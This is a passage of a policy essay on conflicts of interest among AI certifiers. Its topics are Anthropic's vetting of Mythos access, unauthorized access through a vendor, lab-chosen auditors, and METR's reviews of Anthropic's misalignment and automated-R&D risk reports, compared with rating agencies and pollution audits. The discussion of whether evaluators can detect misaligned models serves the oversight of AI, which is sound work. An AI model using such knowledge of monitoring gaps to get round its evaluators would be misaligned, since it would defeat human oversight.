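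The waiting times, however, suggest that Anthropic was not relaxing its reviews to keep clients. In spring, organisations spent two months lobbying it for access to Mythos, as Axios reported, and in autumn Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. A certifier that feared losing clients would be tempted to approve them with little scrutiny. Anthropic had more applicants than it could review and let the queue grow, as a seller with few close competitors can. It might act differently once several companies offer equally good models.

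Unlike emissions garages with restricted prices, developers can also compete on price and quality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos Preview was priced at $25 per million units of input text and $125 per million units of output, after partners had used up their free credits, while Mythos 5.2 is priced at $8 and $40. These are different models, so competition is not the only reason for the fall, but a company that can offer a better or cheaper model has less need to offer an easier check. A nonprofit broker would have neither option, because it does not make the model or set its price.

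OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their login rules. From June 1 OpenAI required individual members using its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection, while organisations could attest that they already had a phishing-resistant login, one that a fake website cannot capture. The FIDO Alliance reported that from September 1 individuals also needed a passkey stored on a physical device to keep their special access. On December 15, 2026, Anthropic will start requiring phishing-resistant login for Defense Access and stop accepting long-lived software keys.

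These rules are evidence against a general decline in security, because they inconvenience customers at both companies. They are much weaker evidence about vetting. A physical key stops someone from stealing an approved member's account, but it doesn't keep out a member whom the company should never have approved. Vetting can therefore loosen even while security rules get stricter. A developer also loses much less by imposing a login rule than by refusing a large customer.

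On the whole, planned expansion and real demand explain the events of 2026 better than a race to the bottom does, though competition probably affected the pace. A firmer answer would require data on the share of applicants refused in each tier over time and the share of approved members later removed for misuse. Anthropic's published rules include neither figure. If the share refused fell sharply each time OpenAI opened its programme further, there would be a much stronger case that competition loosened standards.

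### How outsiders reached Mythos

The first known failure was unauthorized access, which had little to do with how many customers Anthropic approved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents. SiliconANGLE (2026) said that screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account, and that the group had reportedly not used the model for cybersecurity.

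One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments".

The access was reported within two weeks of the launch, so a badly secured model can be discovered sooner than a wrongly rated bond. But the public learned of the access because a member of the group told a journalist, and a group that wanted to attack someone would have had good reason to keep quiet.

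Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 50 organisations and still lost control of it through a supplier. An independent broker, with its own staff and suppliers, would be another place where this could happen, and competing brokers would add several. Even if every broker vetted researchers perfectly, a developer would have more outside systems to worry about than if it used one broker or did the work itself.

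### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The second test concerns the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary AI safety commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators check their safety controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House published in early December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

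Each company therefore writes the standards that its auditor will presumably check, and it chooses that auditor a month before the standards are due. The accord sets no date for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no audit a year later.

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. Another might restrict the audit to areas where it expected to do well. Restricting the audit this way is a kind of shopping that needs only one auditor, since the company chooses which questions the auditor examines.

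Avani Desai has a commercial interest in this argument. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so rules requiring accreditation would bring it business and might keep out some competitors. Her description of the gap is still convincing. She acknowledges that technical testing and traditional auditing are different skills and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. But accreditation may be a weaker remedy than she implies, because the large rating agencies' ratings failed even though the SEC had officially recognised the agencies for decades.

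Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should have expertise, be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic was already working with METR, SecureBio (which specialises in biological risks) and the consulting company Accenture, and was talking to several others. Using several evaluators could give outsiders a fuller picture, because no single organisation knows enough to test everything. It would also let a company quote its most favourable evaluator, unless all of them can publish what they find.

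### An evaluator that criticised its host

METR, the nonprofit that had earlier tested Anthropic's monitoring, has provided the best evidence so far that an auditor chosen by a developer can be trusted. In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. On October 20 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

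METR wrote this review under terms that let Anthropic remove any part of it or veto it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic removed nothing, and its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

METR did not lose its access either. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team's six members can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to leave out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

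METR was critical again under the new arrangement. On November 5 it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), on the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

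This is evidence against the prediction that evaluators who depend on a developer will always go easy on it, but the test is limited because METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times. Similarly, a rating agency that confirms a bond's AAA grade but criticises the bank's reasoning is being honest, but the bank can still sell the bond. A harder test would come if an evaluator found, a week before a planned release, that the model was too dangerous to release.

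The veto makes the October review harder to interpret. If a developer can block reviews, the public sees only the ones it allows, just as investors before 2008 saw only the ratings that issuers had paid to publish. One critical review shows that Anthropic allowed that much criticism, but not whether it blocked any harsher reviews. This is less of a concern now that Anthropic has given up the veto, at least for the embedded team.

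Redactions remain a problem. In a second document published on November 5, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

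Readers of METR's assessment can see from the table that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, so they can trust the conclusions less. Visible rating requests matter for the same reason in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model. Readers still cannot check the reasoning, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An evaluator can also publish its drafts, which lets anyone see whether it became more generous after talking to its client. This was hard to establish for the rating agencies. In March METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of another Anthropic report and published both reviews with an explanation of how they differed.

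Critics still doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for financial auditors. That objection seems fair as a matter of procedure, but METR's published reviews are better evidence of how it behaves than where its office is. The point about authority is more serious, because even a perfectly candid evaluator can only give warnings.

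*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, an Axios article, quotes former METR researcher Lawrence Chan as saying that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. A developer can use its control over access without threatening anyone, for example by giving a critical evaluator less time next year and blaming a busy schedule.

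METR has some protection against pressure to soften its reports because it works with several developers and relies on supporters who presumably value its candour. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Suppose access to each developer is worth 1 to METR, its supporters' trust is worth 6, and it would lose all of this if it were caught softening a report. Softening a report to keep one developer happy gains METR at most 1 and risks all 10, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. An evaluator with one developer and no supporters would lose its only client by being honest and has nothing else to lose if caught, so softening is worthwhile unless exposure is certain. METR would be less protected if the other three developers also avoided evaluators with a reputation for being difficult.

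METR's conduct is therefore weak evidence of how the auditors that other companies hire under the accord will behave. Those companies can read METR's reviews too, and some may choose a different auditor, as issuers chose other rating agencies when Moody's raised its standards for commercial mortgage deals. The figures to watch for AI auditors are how many companies hire an evaluator that has criticised one of them, and how many renew its contract afterwards.

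## Changing who chooses and who pays the certifier

A certifier whose income depends on clients choosing it has a reason to please them. Reformers have tried taking the choice, the payment, or both away from the client. The best test of doing both is an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire an outside auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

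The economists and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They drew 233 plants at random to follow new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
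- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants that were still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where an invented number attracts little attention.

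| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though the first two rows show that auditors still invented some readings.

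Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

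The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so an honest report carried little risk for a plant slightly above it.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Each plant under the new rules got all of the changes, so the experiment cannot show what any one of them would have done alone. Testing them separately would have taken many more plants.

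The parts also support one another. In the earlier inequality, f > p × R, random assignment and flat pay remove most of f, the extra income from pleasing a client. Re-checks raise p, the chance of exposure. Better pay raises R, because an auditor who is struck off loses more.

If the regulator had assigned auditors at random but changed nothing else, a plant could still have bargained the fee down until the auditor could not afford to take samples. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have won work by being known as lenient. With higher pay alone, they could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

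Better auditors cannot be the whole explanation for the result. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. When the accuracy bonuses began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new rules and stayed flat at the others. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the economists did not randomise their timing.

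For access brokers, a similar system would assign each application to a broker at random, pay the same for a refusal as for an approval, and have other reviewers repeat some of the decisions. The repeat reviews would be the hardest part to copy, because nobody can measure a researcher's trustworthiness the way a second engineer can take new readings from the same chimney. Reviewers could still check whether a broker had confirmed an applicant's identity and called the referees. But paying brokers for agreeing with the reviewers might teach them to guess what the reviewers would think instead of forming their own judgement.

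### What happened after the experiment

Gujarat's regulator approved the main changes in 2012 and put some of them into effect in January 2015. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the study, reports that auditors were now assigned to plants at random and paid fixed fees. But by 2019 the regulator had still not introduced on-site re-checks. Officials read the audit reports instead, which is a poor way to detect invented measurements. The permanent system may therefore work less well than the experiment did.

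Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the system and did not adopt it. Then in August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that randomly assign environmental auditors to projects. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's duties, which may let some companies choose their own auditors.

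### Italian towns that lost the right to choose

Italy tried random assignment on a much larger scale. Mayors used to choose the professional auditors who oversee their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ended. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compares towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched.

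The draw broke many ties between auditors and mayors. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share reappointed for a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns with randomly drawn auditors spent 9% more on repaying debt and had 8% larger budget surpluses, mainly because they collected more property tax. The effects were stronger where the earlier auditor was more likely to have been under the mayor's influence, for example where the auditor had been a local resident.

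*Auditors conflict of interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances, including their surpluses, got worse. Some signs of invented figures also became rarer in towns with weak civic ties. A strict auditor could lower a town's reported surplus by making it admit to a deficit, or raise it by making the town collect the taxes it was owed. The two studies' findings differ on whether surpluses rose or fell, so the effect on towns' finances is still uncertain. Their findings are more consistent on whether the auditors became more independent.

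Random assignment can also waste expertise. In a later version of the study, Vannutelli found larger gains where the auditor had more expertise, and suggested there may be a trade-off between an unbiased auditor and a well-informed one. Random assignment among all access brokers might send an application to study a model's internal activity to a broker that knows only biology.

The reform was also partly reversed in December 2019, when large Italian municipalities regained the right to choose the head of their auditors' committee.

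### The plan to assign rating agencies

The US Senate voted for a similar change to bond ratings in May 2010. An amendment by Senator Al Franken would have stopped the issuer of a structured bond, such as a mortgage security, from choosing the agency that gave the bond its first rating. If that agency asked for a larger cushion against losses, the banker could not have taken the deal to a competitor. Issuers might still have bought extra ratings from agencies they liked, but investors would always have seen one rating from an agency the issuer had not chosen.

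The final Dodd-Frank Act weakened the Senate's system. It told the SEC to study the idea and then adopt it unless the SEC decided that an alternative would be better (US Code, 2020). The SEC asked for public comments in 2011, and its staff reported in December 2012. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff described three options: assigning agencies, changing an existing conflict-of-interest rule, or paying agencies in some other way. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reports that the staff wanted more research before any decision.

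The SEC never introduced the system. The exception in the law made it easy not to act, but it was also hard to decide how much work each agency should get. If every agency got an equal share, none would gain by improving its analysis. Giving more work to the more accurate agencies would require measuring accuracy, which can be slow because a bond may take ten years to default.

Assignment would be somewhat easier for access brokers. Each broker might handle hundreds of small applications a year, so chance differences in the applications each broker received would even out. Reviewers could also find careless paperwork within weeks.

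### Payment in advance and limited terms

Smaller reforms let the client keep choosing the certifier but reduce what the certifier gains from being chosen. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. An agency could then keep its fee even if the issuer disliked the rating, but it could still lose the issuer's next deal. Access brokers could charge researchers for every application, approved or not, which would help to the same limited extent.

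Mandatory rotation reduces the future business an agency can lose by refusing to inflate a rating, especially when the client must leave soon. Under a 2013 EU regulation, an agency may rate new resecuritisations (bonds backed by other structured bonds) with assets from the same originator for no more than four years. But the client still picks the replacement, so a reputation for leniency still attracts clients who must leave another agency.

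Rotating auditors may achieve little by itself. Gujarat's old system barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and auditors still falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

The Italian evidence is more favourable to non-renewable terms. Vannutelli found that random assignment had a larger effect in towns where the outgoing auditor was in a first term, and could hope for reappointment, than in towns where the auditor was in a second. This is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the hope of another term makes auditors lenient. A developer that appoints an access broker could give it a single five-year term that the developer can neither renew nor cut short. The broker would then have less reason to turn away critics, unless it hoped to work for another developer afterwards.

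### Charging the people who rely on the rating

Another remedy is to have investors pay for ratings, as they did before the 1970s. Egan-Jones worked this way for many years. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, Xia (2014) examined Egan-Jones's effect on S&P by comparing S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones began rating it.

The study covered 588 firms from 1999 to 2011, according to CFA Institute's digest of it, *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality* (2014). S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in a firm's estimated risk of default, and markets reacted more strongly to its downgrades. S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own, so it was not simply copying its rival.

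Egan-Jones chose which firms to rate, and it may have started with firms that were already worrying investors. S&P might have looked more closely at those firms anyway. Xia used three further methods to test whether Egan-Jones was the cause, and the results make this alternative explanation less likely but do not rule it out.

This result is the opposite of what Becker and Milbourn found when Fitch grew, perhaps because investors, not issuers, paid Egan-Jones. Issuers could hire Fitch as well as S&P, or threaten to, which gave S&P a reason to be generous. They could not hire Egan-Jones to get a better rating. A competitor paid by investors makes it more likely that someone will expose an inflated rating, but it doesn't take issuers' business from S&P, so S&P still has that business to lose if its reputation suffers.

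Free-riding limits how far investor-paid ratings can spread. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) presents a model in which agencies paid by investors are more accurate but never take over the market, because other investors benefit from their work without paying. In the model, these agencies even make society worse off, because they repeat work that someone else has already done. Skreta and Veldkamp also warned that investors might buy too little information if they had to pay for it. Chinese agencies are now testing a compromise. Caixin Global's *China's Scandal-Hit Credit Ratings Industry Seeks a New Beginning* (2025) reports that short summaries will stay free while investors will probably have to pay for the full analysis.

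Investors must also want accurate ratings. US life insurers are investors that can gain from a rating that is too high, and Egan-Jones is now one of the agencies they often use for private ratings.

The issuer-pays arrangement has some advantages. Everyone can see the ratings, and the agencies say issuers give them private information that makes their assessments more accurate (Lee et al., 2021). The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that there is no reason to think other business models produce more useful information in a downturn. The large agencies benefit from that conclusion, so academic comparisons deserve more weight.

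The evidence on investor-paid ratings is mixed. Lee et al. cite three earlier studies that favoured them. But Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that of two issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than the investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Who pays evidently matters, but it does not determine which agency is better.

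For access brokers, the closest equivalent would be to charge developers, who rely on the vetting to protect their models. That would encourage careful checks, but it would also give brokers a reason to turn away the developers' critics. Xia's finding suggests a more promising use of the idea, in which public funders pay a small separate body to publish its own view of some of the brokers' decisions. Researchers could not hire this body in place of a broker, so it could embarrass lenient brokers without lowering its own standards to compete for clients.

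### Insurers in place of chosen auditors

Several proposals in the United States would have governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether an AI developer manages risk adequately. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire one. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), objects that under most of these plans the developer would choose and pay its own IVO. The article proposes mandatory liability insurance instead.

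Developers could still shop for a cheap policy, but an insurer that was too lenient would lose its own money, while an auditor that was too lenient would still collect its fee. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident, which makes the expected cost $10 million a year. An insurer that pretended the chance was 0.5% and charged $5 million would lose an average of $5 million a year.

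Liability can also adapt to new dangers without new rules. LawAI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that liability grows automatically with the risk and lets AI companies choose their own precautions, since they often know best which are cost-effective.

This works best for accidents that are common enough to leave a record. In the example above, the lenient insurer has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a claim. Until a claim comes, it looks more successful than its careful competitors and wins their customers, as lenient rating agencies did during the mortgage boom.

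Very large disasters cause a second problem, because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that costs $100 billion, and the insurer has $5 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $5 million, so a premium based on its own losses would cover a twentieth of the expected harm.

Insurers also know too little about their customers. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models a customer is running or whether its claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and its insurers never developed good ways to verify that customers had the safeguards they claimed. Start-ups are now trying to help insurers price AI risk. An employee of one of them,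 writing for LawAI, asks whether outside verification will "devolve into box-ticking exercises".

Trout (2024) proposes that the government itself insure against AI disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join the scheme and pay according to the risk they created. A government can cover much larger losses than an insurer can, but it would have no better record of past disasters to set prices from. Trout accepts that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. Insurance therefore looks like a reasonable check on ordinary failures but a weak one on the rare catastrophes that worry people most.

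An access broker could carry insurance against stolen logins and accidental leaks, with a higher premium for each researcher who gets deep access. This would make careless approvals expensive, but it would not help researchers the broker unfairly refused, because a refusal never leads to a claim. An insurer might even press brokers to refuse anyone unusual.

### A common fund and a lottery for brokers

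The most useful parts of these remedies can be combined. Suppose four brokers together handle 1,000 applications a year, and a proper review costs $5,000, so the reviews cost $5 million. Repeating a random 20% of them, as in Gujarat, costs another $1 million, and 200 appeals cost $1 million more. Developers pay $4 million of the $7 million total through a levy based on their revenue, and governments and charities pay the rest. The levy deals with free-riding, since a developer that was the only one paying for careful vetting would also be helping any competitor that admitted the same researchers.

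Each broker receives $1.25 million at the start of the year to review 250 applications. It gets the same amount whether it approves 50 of them or 200, and funders do not consider the number of approvals when they renew its budget. But a fixed budget tempts the broker to save money by hardly reading the applications, so it returns whatever it does not spend on reviews.

Researchers apply to the fund, not to a broker. The fund's staff first rule out any broker that has a conflict of interest or lacks the right expertise, and then pick one of the rest at random. A researcher who withdraws and reapplies goes back to the same broker. Otherwise, an unsuitable applicant could keep reapplying until they got a lenient one.

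The table shows how the rules for using several brokers affect error rates. It assumes that three brokers each wrongly approve 5% of unsuitable applicants and a careless fourth wrongly approves 20%. Each of the four wrongly refuses 20% of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Unsuitable applicants who get in | Suitable applicants refused for good |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers try every broker until one approves | 31% | 0.2% |
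| One broker, drawn by lot | 9% | 20% |
| One broker, drawn by lot, and one appeal to another | 17% | 4% |
| Two brokers, drawn by lot, who must both approve | 0.6% | 36% |

An appeal admits most of the suitable applicants who were first rejected, but it nearly doubles the share of unsuitable ones who get in. That may be acceptable when a researcher only wants to send a model questions. When an applicant could copy the model, the fund might require two approvals, even though this turns away more than a third of suitable applicants. Real brokers would often make the same mistakes as each other, so the differences between the rules would be smaller than in the table.

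The lottery also stops brokers from growing by being lenient, because a lenient broker gets no more applications than a strict one. Brokers may instead become too strict, because a leak would embarrass them and an unfair refusal probably would not. The repeat reviews therefore have to cover refusals as well as approvals.

Developers would still control the models, so brokers would still have a reason to please them. In this design, developers agree in advance to give every approved researcher the same access, whichever broker approved them, and to explain any exception in writing to the fund. This would prevent a developer from rewarding an obliging broker with better access than the others, though it could still block a single critic.

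The fund's managers would decide which brokers took part in the draw, so developers might start to pressure the managers instead. To limit this pressure, developers could hold only a minority of the seats on the fund's board and commit to the levy for five years at a time, so they could not stop paying after an embarrassing study.

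## Common minimum standards, shared refusals and tests of the gatekeepers

Remedies less drastic than a lottery let clients keep choosing their certifier but reduce what they gain by choosing a lenient one. A government can license certifiers and set a minimum standard for all of them, certifiers can tell each other which clients they have refused, and inspectors can test the certifiers' decisions.

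### Licensed competition

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose a system in which companies must hire a private regulator. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators, which each work out their own way to achieve it. Companies can choose among these regulators and switch between them. The government keeps checking the results and can suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators if the system covered frontier AI.

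Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete because they think competition would attract investment into technology for overseeing AI, which they doubt governments can build themselves. They expect the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because all of them would have to achieve the same outcomes to keep their licences.

This works only if the government can measure quality. Suppose it wants certifiers to miss no more than 5% of bad cases, but can't detect a shortfall until a certifier misses 15%. A certifier that pays for enough checks to reach 5% has higher costs than its competitors and gets nothing in return. Competition pushes all of them towards 15%, and they keep their licences.

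In some industries the government could measure the quality of private regulators' work fairly well. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could audit random samples of bank transactions to see how much money laundering each regulator had missed. Quality is harder to measure in their example for frontier AI, where a panel of experts would judge whether a testing company's work warrants "high confidence" that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon. They hope more precise measures will follow.

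They accept that private regulators might help companies cheat, and they cite the credit rating agencies as a warning. They say the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. But they expect competitors to report cheats, and think a government could more easily watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies.

That second advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, where there may be no more developers than regulators. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market. Access brokers fit the idea better, because a few brokers might handle thousands of researchers.

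### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create a system of this kind for the largest AI developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees. It had gone no further by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The bill's strictest duties apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). A larger group of developers would need only an auditor to check that they follow their own published safety rules. The main rules for IVOs, from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), are these:

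| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selection | The developer hires any IVO that has a licence |
| Payment | No specific limits |
| Conflicts of interest | The Commerce Department writes the rules, which must cover an IVO's funding and its independence from the AI industry |
| Reports | At least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time |
| Loss of licence | For a misleading plan, lost independence, outdated methods, broken duties, or verifying models whose risks turn out to be inadequately controlled |
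| Second opinions | The department can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings |
| Liability | Nobody can sue an IVO over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct |

The reporting rule is a good defence against one kind of shopping, because a developer could not hide a disappointing report from the government.

The developer could still replace the IVO afterwards. The sections on IVOs don't restrict this or require the developer to explain it. US listed companies must disclose recent disagreements with an auditor they replace, and Congress could add a similar rule for IVOs.

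It is surprising that the bill doesn't limit how IVOs are paid, because it does restrict the auditors who only check compliance. Their fees may not depend on what they find, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Commerce Department could extend these limits to IVOs. But even with a flat fee, an IVO would worry about its next contract, especially with so few clients to win. If six developers qualified and three IVOs had two each, an IVO that lost one client would lose half its income.

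The standard leaves a lot of room for judgement. Under it, a developer manages risk acceptably if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could disagree widely about that, and in Skreta and Veldkamp's model of rating shopping, the incentive to shop is strongest when honest opinions differ most. A developer could choose an IVO known to be optimistic about the benefits of AI, and the government would struggle to prove the IVO's optimism wrong.

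An IVO would keep its licence after a failure if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and could show that the developer's inaction was to blame. This rewards candour, but it might also encourage IVOs to list every conceivable problem, much as rating agencies gave more false warnings after the Dodd-Frank Act.

Immunity from lawsuits reduces what an IVO stands to lose from careless work. A practical argument for it is that few organisations would accept the job if one accident could bring claims for billions of dollars. But Hadfield and Clark blame the rating agencies' failure on two conditions, immunity from lawsuits and too little government oversight. The bill repeats the first, so it relies heavily on government oversight.

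### Can the government see bad work in time?

The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the IVO model and campaigns for it, argues that fixed technical rules would soon be out of date. It wants one public standard, competing verifiers that keep improving their methods, and a government that revokes a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field". Fathom says it takes no corporate donations.

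Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, adds that IVOs would have reputations to protect, because no developer wants one that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. The point about incompetence is fair, but lenient certifiers also tend to be quick and cheap, so a developer's preference for speed and low prices does little to keep standards high.

The threat to revoke a licence has more force, because an IVO could lose all its business at once. Whether it works depends on how soon the government can detect bad work. Suppose careful oversight leaves each developer with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and careless oversight doubles that to 0.2%. With six developers, the chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 97% if oversight is careful and 94% if it is careless. A government that judged oversight only by whether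 a catastrophe had happened would learn almost nothing about its quality.

Fathom's argument is stronger for failures that happen often, such as stolen logins. For rare disasters, the government would have to judge an IVO's methods in advance, and it would need its own expertise to do so. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that develops tests for advanced AI. Hadfield and Clark also accept that governments would still have to hire technical experts under their system. If a government licensed certifiers without that expertise, it would mainly keep out those that are obviously unqualified.

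### Connecticut and California

Two states have already passed laws. Connecticut's consumer protection department must run a pilot of third-party verification, according to UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary*. AI Frontiers reports that the department may approve up to five independent verification organizations, and that certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

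That legal benefit gives companies a reason to take part, but it may also lead them to prefer an easy verifier. If courts treat all five IVOs' certificates alike, as insurance regulators do with approved agencies' ratings, a company gains no extra legal benefit by choosing the strictest. Connecticut could learn a lot from its pilot by recording which IVOs each company considered, which it hired and how often each IVO refused a certificate.

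California's SB 813 became law on September 9, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The March 2025 version would have given companies immunity from civil claims over AI products that a designated private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations*, 2025). The final law takes effect on January 1, and Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a voluntary framework. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) will need suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess.

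McNerney's summary doesn't mention any immunity. Without a legal reward, a company gains less from a lenient certificate, but it also has less reason to seek certification at all.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

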